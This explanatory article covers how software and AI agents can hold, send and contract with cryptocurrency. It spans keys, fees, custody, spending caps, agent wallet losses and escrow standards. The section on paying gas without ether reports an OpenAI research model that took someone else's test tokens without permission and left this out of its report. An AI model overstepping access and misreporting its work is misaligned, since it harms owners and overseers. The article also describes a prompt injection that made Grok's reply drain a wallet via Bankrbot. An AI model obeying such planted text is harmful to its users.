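# Cryptocurrency and smart contracts as a way for software to hold, send and contract for money

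## What it means for software to use money without permission

Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a blockchain instead of in a bank's books. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, run by people who need not know one another. Each computer keeps a copy and updates it by the same published rules. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency to work in practice, started in 2009. Ethereum followed in 2015 and let users create smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that hold money and pay it out by their own rules.

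People designed cryptocurrency systems for human use, but the rules do not require a user to be human. A program can generate the secret number that controls a blockchain address, then receive and spend funds there without a company first opening an account for it. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, examines banks and payment systems as places to control AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal. The post acknowledges that an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet (the software or service that stores the secret numbers and uses them to authorize payments) could transact under a pseudonym outside those controls.

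### What a bank requires

Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a US bank must obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before it opens an account. For a US customer, the identification number is a taxpayer number. Companies, partnerships and trusts can also be customers, and they can prove they exist with documents such as articles of incorporation. The bank must verify enough of this information to reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. It also needs written procedures for when to turn an applicant away and when to close an account because verification has failed.

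A program has no date of birth or articles of incorporation to give a bank. Someone can form a company and let software run it, but then the company is the customer. FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), the manual US bank examiners use, defines a customer as a person who opens a new account. If an individual opens an account for something that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the bank identifies that individual. If an agent opens one on behalf of another person, the bank identifies the other person. The manual's "agent" is a human or corporate representative, and the definitions don't mention software. Still, whichever clause a bank applied to an AI agent, it would end up recording the name of a person or a company.

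Some products come close to giving software an account of its own. In April 2026 the financial technology company Meow announced that an AI agent could apply for a business checking account, issue cards and send wires (Crawford, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*). In Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), one user described typing a single prompt, after which the agent worked through the application alone until it reached the verification documents, which needed a human's sign-off. Under Meow's default settings, a person must also approve each payment the agent requests. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), the payments company Ant International introduced a similar business account in September 2026, which agents use under permissions that the business sets.

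In each case the automated connection acts for a verified customer, but the customer's permission may not be enough. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in October that AI agents unvetted by banks were accessing US accounts, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain the risk. According to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval* (2026), some customers had given the agents their own logins, so the access was not necessarily hacking, but sharing logins this way can break a bank's policies even when the customer has agreed to it.

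In March 2026, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote of AI agents in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." Armstrong had a commercial interest in the claim, since Coinbase had launched wallets for AI agents the month before, as FinTech Weekly pointed out in *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026). But his remark about bank accounts is a fair summary of the US rule, at least for an account in the agent's own name. Whether he is right about wallets depends on how a blockchain works.

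### A ledger without a bank

The Ethereum white paper (2014) starts from an ordinary bank ledger with two customers, each of whom has $50. Alice sends Bob $20.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $50 | $50 |
| After the payment | $30 | $70 |

If Alice had tried to send $70, the rules would have returned an error and left both balances unchanged. Applying rules like these is more or less all a payment system has to do, and at a bank, one company does it.

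A blockchain does the same arithmetic with addresses instead of names. An address is a public identifier, like an account number, that anyone can send funds to. On most blockchains, software derives it from a private key, a secret number that authorizes spending from the address. The user's own software picks this key at random, so nobody has to issue it. The range is so large (about 10^77 possible keys in Bitcoin) that the chance of picking somebody else's is negligible. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the currency, suggests that a recipient generate a new key for each payment, which shows how easy addresses are to create. When Alice pays Bob, the computers on the network check that the payment carries a signature only Alice's key could have produced and that the funds are there. Neither check depends on whether Alice is a person or a script running on a server.

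When many computers keep copies of a ledger, the copies can show payments in different orders, a problem that a bank does not have. Alice could send the same $50 to Bob and to Carol at the same moment, and some computers would receive Bob's payment first while others received Carol's. This is called double-spending, and the usual solution was to have a central company see every payment and decide which came first. Nakamoto instead used a form of consensus, the procedure by which the computers agree on a single order of events. Some of the computers gather recent payments into a block and compete to solve a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error. The winner adds its block to the chain, on average every ten minutes, and collects newly created coins as a reward. All the computers treat the longest chain as the true one.

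To reverse a payment, a cheat has to redo the puzzle for the block containing it and for every block after that, while the rest of the network keeps adding more. Nakamoto calculated that someone with 10% of the network's computing power has about a 20% chance of succeeding after one further block has been added, and about a 0.02% chance after six. If the cheat has 30% of the power, the recipient has to wait for 24 blocks before the risk drops below 0.1%. In 2022, Ethereum replaced the puzzle with proof-of-stake, which weights participants by how much of the currency they commit instead of how much computing power they have.

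Anyone with computing power or coins can also join this process, whereas an older design might have required a place on an approved list. Nakamoto notes that the computers need no identification. Open entry makes a payment harder to block. If one participant leaves Alice's payment out of a block, the next can include it, and keeping it out for good would take something like a majority of the network acting together.

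Anyone can still read the amounts and addresses of these payments. A blockchain doesn't require names, but if somebody connects an address to its owner, the owner's other payments may be exposed too.

### Programs on the ledger

The idea of a contract that software carries out is older than any blockchain. The computer scientist Nick Szabo described it in Szabo (1994), *Smart Contracts*, as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract", and one of its aims was to reduce the need for trusted intermediaries. One hypothetical example is a car bought on credit. If the buyer stops paying, the software returns control of the car keys to the bank, preferably not while the car is moving at freeway speed. In a later essay, also called *Smart Contracts*, Szabo described the vending machine, which dispenses a drink to anyone who puts in enough coins, as the real-life ancestor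 of the idea. Szabo used "smart" to mean only that such contracts could do more than paper ones, and wrote that "No use of artificial intelligence is implied" (quoted by FutureLearn).

Szabo's contracts lacked money that software could hold without a company behind it. The electronic cash schemes of the 1980s and 1990s relied on a central intermediary, which is why they failed to catch on, according to the Ethereum paper. Bitcoin removed the intermediary. Its paper, published in October 2008 (Antonopoulos and Harding, *Mastering Bitcoin*, 2023), briefly mentions that escrow could easily protect buyers. Bitcoin supported simple conditions on spending, such as requiring signatures from two of three named keys, but its scripting language had no loops and could not track an agreement with several stages.

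Ethereum was the response to those limits. Its inventor, Vitalik Buterin, recalled writing the first draft of the white paper in November 2013 (Buterin (2014), *Ethereum*), although ethereum.org dates the proposal to 2014. An Ethereum account is controlled either by a private key, as in Bitcoin, or by code. A code-controlled account has its own balance, and whenever it receives a payment or message, its program runs and may send money onward. Every computer that validates the block runs the same program and must get the same result, so nobody can stop the program by switching off a single server. The white paper compares these contracts to "autonomous agents", a phrase that is now misleading because they are fixed code that runs only when something triggers it.

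Most of the remaining terms describe things people have built from smart contracts. A token is a unit of value that a smart contract records. The Ethereum paper's sample token takes four lines of code, which check that the sender has enough, subtract the amount from one balance and add it to the other, as in the table above. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep the value of a currency, usually one US dollar. In the most common arrangement, a company, the issuer, takes in dollars, creates tokens and promises to redeem them. The Ethereum paper already described this arrangement and also gave the issuer the right to revoke units. It added that issuers "are not always trustworthy". Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is trading, lending and similar services run by smart contracts instead of by brokers and banks.

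Transactions are expensive when every computer has to repeat every calculation, so much activity has moved to layer 2 blockchains. These are cheaper and record their results on a larger blockchain, as Base does on Ethereum. Layer 2 systems now handle millions of transactions, according to a note above the old white paper on ethereum.org.

### Five acts, and who can refuse each

The usual word for this is "permissionless", meaning that any person or program that follows the technical rules can take part without approval or an identity check. The word describes the base layer of Bitcoin or Ethereum fairly accurately, but people stretch it to cover whatever a user might want to do with the money. A program that can receive a coin without anyone's permission may still be unable to rent an office with it. It helps to separate five acts and ask who can refuse each one.

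| Act | What the program does | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Generates a key and receives funds at the address | Nobody, for a blockchain's own currency; the issuer, for a stablecoin that it can freeze |
| Sending | Signs a payment and pays a network fee | A majority of the network; again the issuer, for a stablecoin |
| Contracting | Uses a smart contract or creates one | The contract's code, where its author wrote in restrictions |
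| Buying | Pays someone for goods or a service | The seller |
| Converting | Exchanges cryptocurrency for money in a bank | The exchange, and the bank that receives the money |

The actions lower in the table are easier for someone to refuse. Holding and sending involve only the network, unless the program uses a token with an issuer. Buying requires a willing seller, and most sellers do not accept cryptocurrency. Converting to dollars brings back the identification rule, because the dollars have to go into an account that belongs to a customer. A program that earns and spends the same token can put off converting indefinitely, as long as it can buy what it needs with that token.

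### Whose key it is

The program's owner may also be able to refuse a payment, which the loose phrase "agents with wallets" tends to obscure. Two programs can make identical payments from identical-looking addresses even though one spends with a key that only it holds and the other spends an allowance that a human can cut off.

The allowance, as the industry calls it, is the more common arrangement in commercial products. Nathan McCauley, who runs the US crypto bank Anchorage Digital, uses the term in the company's report *Who Banks the Agents?* for a separate account with a limited sum and rules attached. The report's main argument is that an agent can hold a wallet but cannot open an account, pass identity checks or offer recourse when it errs, so a federally chartered bank has to do these things for it. Part of its case is that the account should enforce the spending limit, because a malicious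 instruction planted in something the agent reads could override a limit the agent enforces itself, but not one the account enforces. Anchorage Digital, which sells accounts of this kind, concludes that the allowance belongs in a bank, but a smart contract can hold the money and enforce a cap just as well, as the report more or less grants for small purchases. The report's case for a bank is stronger on mistakes, because a custodian can freeze or decline a suspicious payment, whereas a stablecoin transfer to the wrong party is final, with no chargeback or institution to appeal to.

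Other designs require a person to approve every transaction. Yellow's *Can You Trust an AI With Your Crypto?* describes one from the payments company MoonPay, in which the agent proposes trades and a person must confirm each one on a physical device. The article also describes Coinbase's wallets for agents, which let the software hold and spend funds on its own.

Self-custody means holding one's own private keys instead of leaving them with a company. A program uses money without permission most fully when it has the only copy of its key, because no person can then sign for it or veto its next payment. Such a program owns its money only in a practical sense, since a court would probably look for a human or a company behind the funds. Even this practical control is fragile, because whoever runs the computer can usually read the key from its memory or turn the machine off.

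## How a program holds and sends cryptocurrency

### From a random number to a final payment

To create an address, a program first picks a private key, k, which is a random whole number of up to 256 binary digits. It then calculates a public key, K = kG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying G by k means adding k copies of G together, and shortcuts make this almost instant. No published method lets an ordinary computer recover k from K in a practical amount of time. On Ethereum, the program next runs K through a hash function, which scrambles any input into a number of fixed length, and uses the last 20 bytes of the result as its address. The program can do all of this without an internet connection, so it doesn't need anyone's permission.

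A program has to do even less to receive funds. The sender specifies the program's address and the network updates the balance, whether or not the program is running. The program can check its balance later by querying a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger. It can't refuse a payment, so strangers can send it unsolicited tokens. In 2026, an attacker used such tokens to help empty an AI agent's wallet.

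To spend, the program builds a transaction, which Cyfrin's *The Complete Lifecycle of an Ethereum Transaction*, a lesson for developers, describes as a signed message from an account owner telling the network to do something. The message includes the recipient, the amount, limits on the fee and a sequence number, which Ethereum calls a nonce. According to MetaMask's *Transaction types*, documentation from a widely used wallet, the nonce is the number of transactions the sender has already made. An address's first payment is therefore number 0 and its eighteenth is number 17. The network accepts each number once, in order. Otherwise, a shopkeeper who received $5 from the program could submit the same signed message again and again until the account was empty. (Bitcoin manages without a counter because each payment uses up particular coins.)

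Sequence numbers can cause problems for automated senders. If payment 17 gets stuck because its fee is too low, payments 18 and 19 wait behind it until the program sends 17 again with a higher fee. If two copies of a program share a key, both may sign a payment numbered 17, and the network will accept only one of them.

To sign the transaction, the program hashes it to a number, h, and picks a fresh random number, t. It calculates the point tG and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as r. Then it calculates

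s = (h + rk) / t

where all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair (r, s). Someone who knows K but not k can check it by calculating (hG + rK) / s. Because K = kG, this equals tG, whose horizontal coordinate must be r. If anyone changes the amount or the recipient, h changes and the check fails. Ethereum software can even work out the sender's address from the signature, as Nethereum's *Understand Transaction Types* explains. The scheme does have a trap for careless programmers: if a program signs two different payments with the same t, anyone can solve the two equations for k. In 2013 a faulty random number generator in Android phones let thieves empty Bitcoin wallets this way.

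The program then sends the signed transaction to a node, which checks it and passes it on to other nodes, where it waits to be included in a block. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks one validator, a participant that has committed some of Ethereum's currency, ether, to propose the next block. Once a block includes the payment, the recipient can see it, but a block this recent can still drop out of the chain. Under normal conditions, enough validators have voted for the block after about 13 minutes to make it final. Reversing the payment after that would require validators with at least a third of all committed ether to break the rules in a way others could prove, and they would lose the ether they committed. Bitcoin payments never become final in this way, but the chance of a reversal falls as more blocks are added, as Nakamoto calculated.

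### What a payment costs

Each step of computation on Ethereum uses a set amount of gas. A plain transfer of ether takes 21,000 gas, and a transfer of a stablecoin, which has to run the token's contract, takes around 65,000. The fee is

gas used × (base fee + priority fee)

with both fees in gwei, or billionths of an ether, per unit of gas. The protocol sets the base fee and destroys the ether that pays it. The priority fee is a tip to whoever produces the block.

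If the two fees add up to 2 gwei, a stablecoin transfer costs 65,000 × 2 = 130,000 gwei, or 0.00013 ether. With ether at $1,700, that is about $0.22. Ether closed at $1,328 on December 5, 2026, its lowest close of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026), and at that price the transfer costs about $0.17. A total of 2 gwei is now high, as CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives a median of 0.062 gwei for November 26. At that median, with ether at $1,328, the same transfer costs about half a cent.

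Fees don't always stay this low. When blocks are full, the base fee can rise by 12.5% per block, so 20 full blocks in a row, or four minutes of heavy demand, would multiply it by more than ten. A program can limit what it pays by setting a maximum price per unit of gas. If the maximum is 3 gwei and the base fee goes above that, the payment waits. A transaction left out of a block costs nothing, but one that gets in and then fails still pays the fee, according to *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle*, from the layer 2 Base's own documentation. The gas amounts may change as well. In November 2026 developers postponed a test of Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade, because of risks in its new gas accounting, NewsBTC reported in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Testnet Step Over Gas-Accounting Risks* (2026).

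### Paying gas without ether

A program with a budget in dollars has a reason not to hold much ether, because its price can fall quickly. On the afternoon of December 4, ether was at $1,496.59, according to EconoTimes' *Ether Drops Below $1,500 as Bitcoin, BNB and Solana Decline* (2026). By the close on the following day it had lost another 11%. A program can avoid these swings by holding stablecoins, but it normally can't move them without ether, because the protocol takes the transaction fee in ether from the sending account. An address with $500 in stablecoins and no ether can't even swap a dollar's worth for ether by an ordinary transaction, since the swap also requires a fee.

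In one test, an AI agent that had no tokens to pay for gas took someone else's. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to get a trading app running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum, but gave it no funded wallet. As Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, the model failed to get free test tokens, then wrote a script that checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases (the words that unlock a wallet) were public. It found one with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees. According to its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only during an audit in September. The tokens were worth almost nothing, but the same script would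 work on real funds if their owner had exposed the recovery phrase.

The usual solution is sponsorship, where someone else pays the gas. Under a standard called ERC-4337, in use since 2023, the program keeps its money in a smart contract and signs a request instead of a transaction. A service called a bundler combines several requests into one ordinary transaction and pays the gas in ether. A shared contract checks each signature, and another contract, the paymaster, reimburses the bundler. The paymaster's owner may do this for free to attract users, or charge the program's account a few cents in stablecoins.

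ERC-4337 doesn't by itself help an ordinary address that already holds money. EIP-7702, which Ethereum adopted in May 2025, lets the holder of the address's key authorize the address to run a contract's code. Someone else can submit the signed authorization and pay the transaction fee. Some stablecoins have a simpler method built in, where the holder signs a transfer and anyone may submit it. The facilitators that process x402 payments for web services use this method.

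If a program relies on a paymaster to sponsor its fees, the company running the paymaster can refuse certain addresses or ask customers to identify themselves. The program then loses part of what made the blockchain attractive. It can avoid this by keeping a little ether to pay its own fees. At the late-November fee and the December 5 price, $1 of ether would pay for nearly 190 stablecoin transfers.

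### Companies along the route

Most programs don't run their own node, which requires a couple of terabytes of fast storage and a constant connection. They send transactions through a company such as Infura or Alchemy, which can refuse them. In March 2022, Infura accidentally cut off users in Venezuela while adjusting its systems to comply with sanctions. That August, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes users' funds to hide where they came from, and both companies blocked requests to it. These restrictions applied only to the companies' own services, so a program could still send the same signed transaction through another provider or its own node.

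On a layer 2, one company often decides which transactions to include and in what order, as Coinbase does on Base. In June 2024 the operator of another layer 2, Linea, stopped producing blocks for about an hour after a theft from an exchange there, and blocked the thief's addresses. The episode showed that the operator could also stop every other user's transactions. If Coinbase leaves out a transaction on Base, the user can submit it through a contract on Ethereum, and Base's rules require Coinbase to include it within about 12 hours. That is fast enough for recovering savings, but too slow for a program that has to pay for something immediately.

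Ethereum itself has no single operator, but most of its validators leave the assembly of their blocks to specialized companies called builders. Builders are better at arranging transactions for profit, and they compete by offering to pay validators to use their blocks. The blocks usually pass through intermediaries called relays. After the Tornado Cash sanctions, several large builders and relays left out transactions that involved the listed addresses. According to MEV Watch, a website that tracked relays with such policies, these relays handled 79% of new blocks at the peak in November 2022 and 47% by mid-February 2023. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) also counted builders and validators, and attributed 46% of Ethereum blocks to participants that meant to comply with the sanctions. The affected transactions took 85% longer on average to be included in a block after Ethereum's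 move to proof-of-stake.

If 79% of blocks exclude a payment and each block is an independent draw, the average wait is 1/0.21, or just under five blocks, which is about a minute. The chance of still waiting after 30 blocks, or six minutes, is 0.79^30, less than 0.1%. A delay of a minute can cost a trader money, but a program that can wait a few minutes will almost always still be able to pay.

The decline came mostly from validators switching to new relays that didn't filter, and from the Treasury taking Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025. Changes to the protocol contributed little. The Glamsterdam upgrade, which developers were still testing in November 2026, would let validators deal with builders without a relay, but builders could still leave transactions out. Under a separate proposal, FOCIL, a small committee of randomly chosen validators would list the pending transactions they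 can see, and other validators would vote against a block that left those out despite having room for them. Developers put FOCIL off to a later upgrade. Until then, users depend on enough builders and validators choosing not to filter.

### Where the key is kept

None of these companies can spend the program's money. Spending it requires the key or the power to make the key's holder sign. The table compares four ways of keeping the key.

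| Where the key is | Who can stop a payment | Who can restore lost access | Who can steal the funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own storage | Whoever runs the computer, by shutting it down | Anyone with a backup of the key | Anyone who reads the key, including the operator |
| With a custodian | The custodian | The custodian, for a customer it recognizes | The custodian's staff, or an intruder who gets into its systems or uses the program's login |
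| Split among three parties, any two of whom can sign | Any two parties | The two parties who still have their shares | Any two parties together |
| Sealed hardware | Whoever runs the machine, by shutting it down | Nobody, unless the code makes backups | Someone who breaks the hardware or controls updates to the code |

Keeping the key in a file is the cheapest arrangement and gives the program the most independence, as long as nobody else reads the file. But if an AI agent's model can read its own key, someone may persuade it to reveal the key, and no later payment is then safe. Developers have started to separate the model from the key. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes projects that isolate the power to sign and add permission checks before signing.

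With a custodian, the program never has access to the key. It logs in to a company's service and requests a payment, much as it would at a bank, and the company can decline. The custodian also normally asks who owns the account.

Several parties can also share control of a wallet. In a multisignature wallet, a smart contract or script releases money only when enough separate keys have signed. In threshold signing, each party holds one share of a single key, and the parties calculate a joint signature without ever assembling the key. If t of n parties must sign, any n − t + 1 of them can block a payment by refusing, and the money can still be moved if n − t keys or shares are lost. An agent, its owner and a security company might hold one share each in a two-of-three wallet. The agent and the company would sign routine payments, and the owner and the company could recover the money if the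 agent's machine failed. But extra signatures don't help much if the signers can't see what they are signing. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet needed several people's signatures, by tampering with the web page on which those people reviewed the transfer.

A program comes closest to owning its money when it runs on sealed hardware. Some processors can run code in an encrypted area of memory that the machine's operator can't read, and can produce a signed statement of exactly which code is running there. A program can generate its key in that memory and keep it there. The operator can still unplug the machine, and the money is then lost to everyone unless the code has copied the key to other sealed machines. Academic researchers also showed in October 2025 that the seal can be broken. Their attack, TEE.fail, extracted secrets from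 current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. It requires physical access to the machine, which the operator usually has and an outside hacker doesn't.

### Caps and allowed recipients

Storing the key safely doesn't stop the program itself from signing a bad payment. Owners can limit the damage with a spending cap and a list of allowed recipients, which either a custodian or a smart contract can enforce. A contract keeps a running total of each day's spending. When the program requests a payment, the contract checks that the recipient is on the list and that the payment wouldn't take the day's total over the cap. If either check fails, the contract rejects the payment. Usually the program has a limited key that works only within these rules, and the owner has another key that can change them.

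A cap of $100 on each payment doesn't cap the total, because an attacker can request the payment a thousand times. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one rule for the size and recipient of each payment and another for cumulative amounts and repeated actions. A list of allowed recipients is stricter, but an agent that buys from new sellers every day can't work with a short one. If the list includes an exchange contract that can send its output anywhere, money can still reach addresses that aren't on the list. Under EIP-7702, the original key keeps full power over the address, so a cap in the added code doesn't bind anyone who holds that key.

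### Agents that lost money

Researchers had warned about most of this before the larger losses of 2026. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security research on AI agents for blockchains, described the risks of agents that misread a user's intent, agents with more access to a wallet than they need, and attackers who plant false memories in an agent. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) added faulty tool use and software bugs.

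In March 2025 AIXBT, an AI agent that posts market commentary, lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. The agent's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, a person affiliated with the project said the agent had not been tricked, and that an intruder had got into a dashboard and queued two malicious replies. The second version seems likelier to me, if only because a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. The Block reported in *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) that the team moved its keys afterwards. This protected what was left but couldn't reverse the transfer.

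In February 2026 a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde made a simpler mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built it to turn $50,000 into $1 million. A stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, worth about $320. The agent instead sent roughly 52.4 million of its own LOBSTAR tokens, about 5% of the supply, with a market value of about $442,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). Observers suspected a misplaced decimal or a fault in the interface. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) instead attributes the error to a crash that wiped the agent's memory of its balance, so that it mistook its entire holding for a recent purchase. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. Pash could not take any of the tokens back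 under Solana's rules.

The best-documented trick involved two AI systems, Bankrbot and xAI's chatbot Grok. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted on X. Its maker, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with the bot, and Grok's account had one. In May 2026 an attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked larger transfers, then got Grok to decode a hidden message. Bankrbot treated Grok's public reply as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that nobody had stolen a private key.

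About 80% of the money was returned. Bankr's founder announced the return, but a group representing DRB holders said the attacker offered it only after the community found his personal details. The remaining 20% was still in dispute when BeInCrypto published *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr also said that it held no keys and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet, which is hard to reconcile with BeInCrypto's report that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Bankr's software could have refused the transfer. An earlier version ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the safeguard was lost in a rewrite. Bankr has since added a stricter safeguard and let users turn off actions triggered by replies on X.

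Two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. Bankr locked its system and promised to repay all losses. According to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*, Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, again blamed the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, and identified three addresses tied to the attacker that together held $440,000. The victims may have lost a different amount.

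A modest cap on transfers would have limited the damage to Lobstar Wilde and Grok's wallet, whatever the agents believed. Hua and colleagues similarly argue that, in both cases, software could check a payment's amount and recipient without knowing how anyone persuaded the agent. They also propose a way to compensate victims. A company that offers an agent puts a deposit in a smart contract and promises a fixed payout if the agent breaks a stated rule. The agent's actions go into a log, and the system stores fingerprints of the log on a blockchain so that the company can't change it unnoticed. A customer who spots a violation files a claim with a small bond, and an independent verifier checks the log. If the company doesn't hand over the log within three days, the customer wins the claim.

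On three sets of test tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and actions more explicitly. It wrongly reported a violation in 6.7% of clean runs with the original software and 7.4% with the changed version. The payout is also limited to the amount the company chooses. The researchers' example is 0.1 ether, about $133 at the December 5 price, and a company would have to lock up several thousand times as much to cover a loss like Lobstar Wilde's.

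## How smart contracts carry out agreements between programs

### What happens when a program calls a contract

A smart contract can enforce simple rules, such as a spending cap. It can also hold money for two programs that can't rely on each other, and pay one of them once that program has completed its side of the agreement.

Every contract consists of code and stored data. PlatON's *Introduction to Smart Contracts* gives an example with one stored number and two functions, "set", which changes the number, and "get", which returns it. Anyone can call "set" and overwrite the number unless the developer adds a check that the caller's address matches the owner's. If a contract holds money, forgetting a check like this can let a stranger empty it.

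Any program can create a contract by sending its code in a transaction and paying the gas. The OpenAI model that took someone else's test ether in June 2026 spent it on creating a contract, according to *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (The Hacker News, 2026). To use an existing contract, a program sends a transaction with the contract's address, the function to run, the inputs and sometimes money. Ethereum's nodes all get the same result because they process transactions one at a time in the same order, as Peng, Wu and Zhou explain in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026).

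A transaction either completes or changes nothing except the sender's balance, which falls by the fee. A contract can move two tokens in one transaction, so that if one transfer fails, the other doesn't happen either. This lets two programs trade tokens without either going first. Some DeFi services also use this property to lend large sums without collateral, since the loan is reversed unless the borrower repays it within the same transaction.

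Wang and Malluhi point out that smart contracts can't start themselves. If a contract provides for a refund on Friday, the refund isn't paid until someone sends a transaction to collect it.

Contracts also can't keep data secret on their own, because every node needs the data to run the code, and anyone can run a node. A contract can instead store the hash of a secret, then check the secret against the hash when someone reveals it later. But Wang and Malluhi prove that some everyday agreements can't be written as smart contracts. Their proof draws on secure multiparty computation, the study of how people can calculate something together without showing one another their data.

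A contract can't look anything up outside the blockchain. If its code could load a web page, one node might load the page before a price changed and another just after, and their copies of the ledger would no longer match. An oracle is a service that puts outside data on the blockchain, where every node reads the same value. In an example from Collins's *Oracles*, Alice bets 20 ether on who will become the next US president. The contract can hold the stake, but it needs an oracle to supply the election result.

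### An escrow for 100 USDC

Suppose one program is buying a file of 10,000 product records from another for 100 USDC, a stablecoin issued by the US company Circle. Whichever program goes first, by paying or by sending the file, may get nothing in return.

The seller encrypts the file, sends it directly to the buyer and tells the buyer the hash of the decryption key. They agree on a contract that stores both addresses, the price, the hash and a deadline of noon on Friday. The buyer authorizes the contract to take 100 USDC and calls its deposit function. The contract can now pay out in only two ways. Before the deadline, it pays the seller if someone submits a key that matches the hash. After the deadline, if nobody has done so, it returns the money to the buyer on request.

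If all goes well, the seller submits the key on Thursday. The nodes hash it, find that it matches, and record the payment. The key is now public, so the buyer copies it from the blockchain and opens the file. Strangers can see the key too, but they don't have the file.

If the seller never submits the key, the buyer waits until noon on Friday and calls the refund function, losing some time and a small fee. In both cases the code determines the outcome, and no one has to make a judgment.

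The seller has to be careful about timing, because other people can usually see a transaction while it waits to be included in a block. If the seller submits the key at 11:59 and the transaction misses the deadline, the buyer can read the key and still get the refund. A low fee or a block builder that filters transactions can cause a delay of a few minutes, which could cost the seller the whole price.

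The contract doesn't protect the buyer if the key works but the file contains gibberish, because it pays once the key matches the hash. The buyer could have insisted on a stricter test, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The seller could use one to prove that the encrypted file has 10,000 rows, each with a valid barcode. But no calculation on the file alone can show that the products exist or that the prices are right. Skadden's *An Introduction to Smart Contracts and Their Potential and Inherent Limitations* (2018), a law firm's guide, likewise describes smart contracts as best suited to payments after a defined event and to penalties that depend on objective conditions.

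For anything else, the two programs need to agree in advance on who will decide. An oracle can work if the question has a public answer, such as whether a parcel arrived. But the oracle then decides who gets the money, and it can be wrong. In March 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket had staked about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States that month. Polymarket's oracle, UMA, settles disputes by a vote of its token holders. They voted yes, although there was no deal, and Polymarket did not refund the losers.

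### A proposed standard for hiring programs

In *ERC-8183* (February 2026), Crapis, Lim and colleagues proposed a standard escrow for jobs between AI agents. The proposal was still a draft in late November. A client chooses an evaluator when creating a job and deposits the payment. A provider does the work, and the evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid.

| Stage | Who can act | Where the money goes |
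|---|---|---|
| Open | The client and the provider set a price; the client can cancel | Nowhere, as the client hasn't deposited it yet |
| Funded | The provider can submit work; the evaluator can reject the job | Back to the client after a rejection |
| Submitted | Only the evaluator can approve or reject | To the provider after an approval, to the client after a rejection |
| Past the deadline with no decision | Anyone can request the refund | Back to the client |

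The client can't withdraw its deposit before the deadline, which protects a provider that has started work. In the *ERC-8183* discussion on a developers' forum, one participant asked why the client couldn't itself release the money to the provider, since most jobs end without a dispute and this would be faster and more private. The draft does let the client act as its own evaluator. The client could then approve the work immediately, but it could also reject good work and still keep the work.

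A separate evaluator is only as reliable as whoever runs it. Anyone can create a second address, so the provider may not be able to tell whether a supposedly neutral evaluator is really the client. If the evaluator goes offline, the client gets the money back after the deadline even if the work was fine. In the draft's sample code, the evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund, so the two sides could race to get their transactions recorded first. The sample code takes any evaluator's fee only from approved payments, which gives a paid evaluator a reason to approve bad work.

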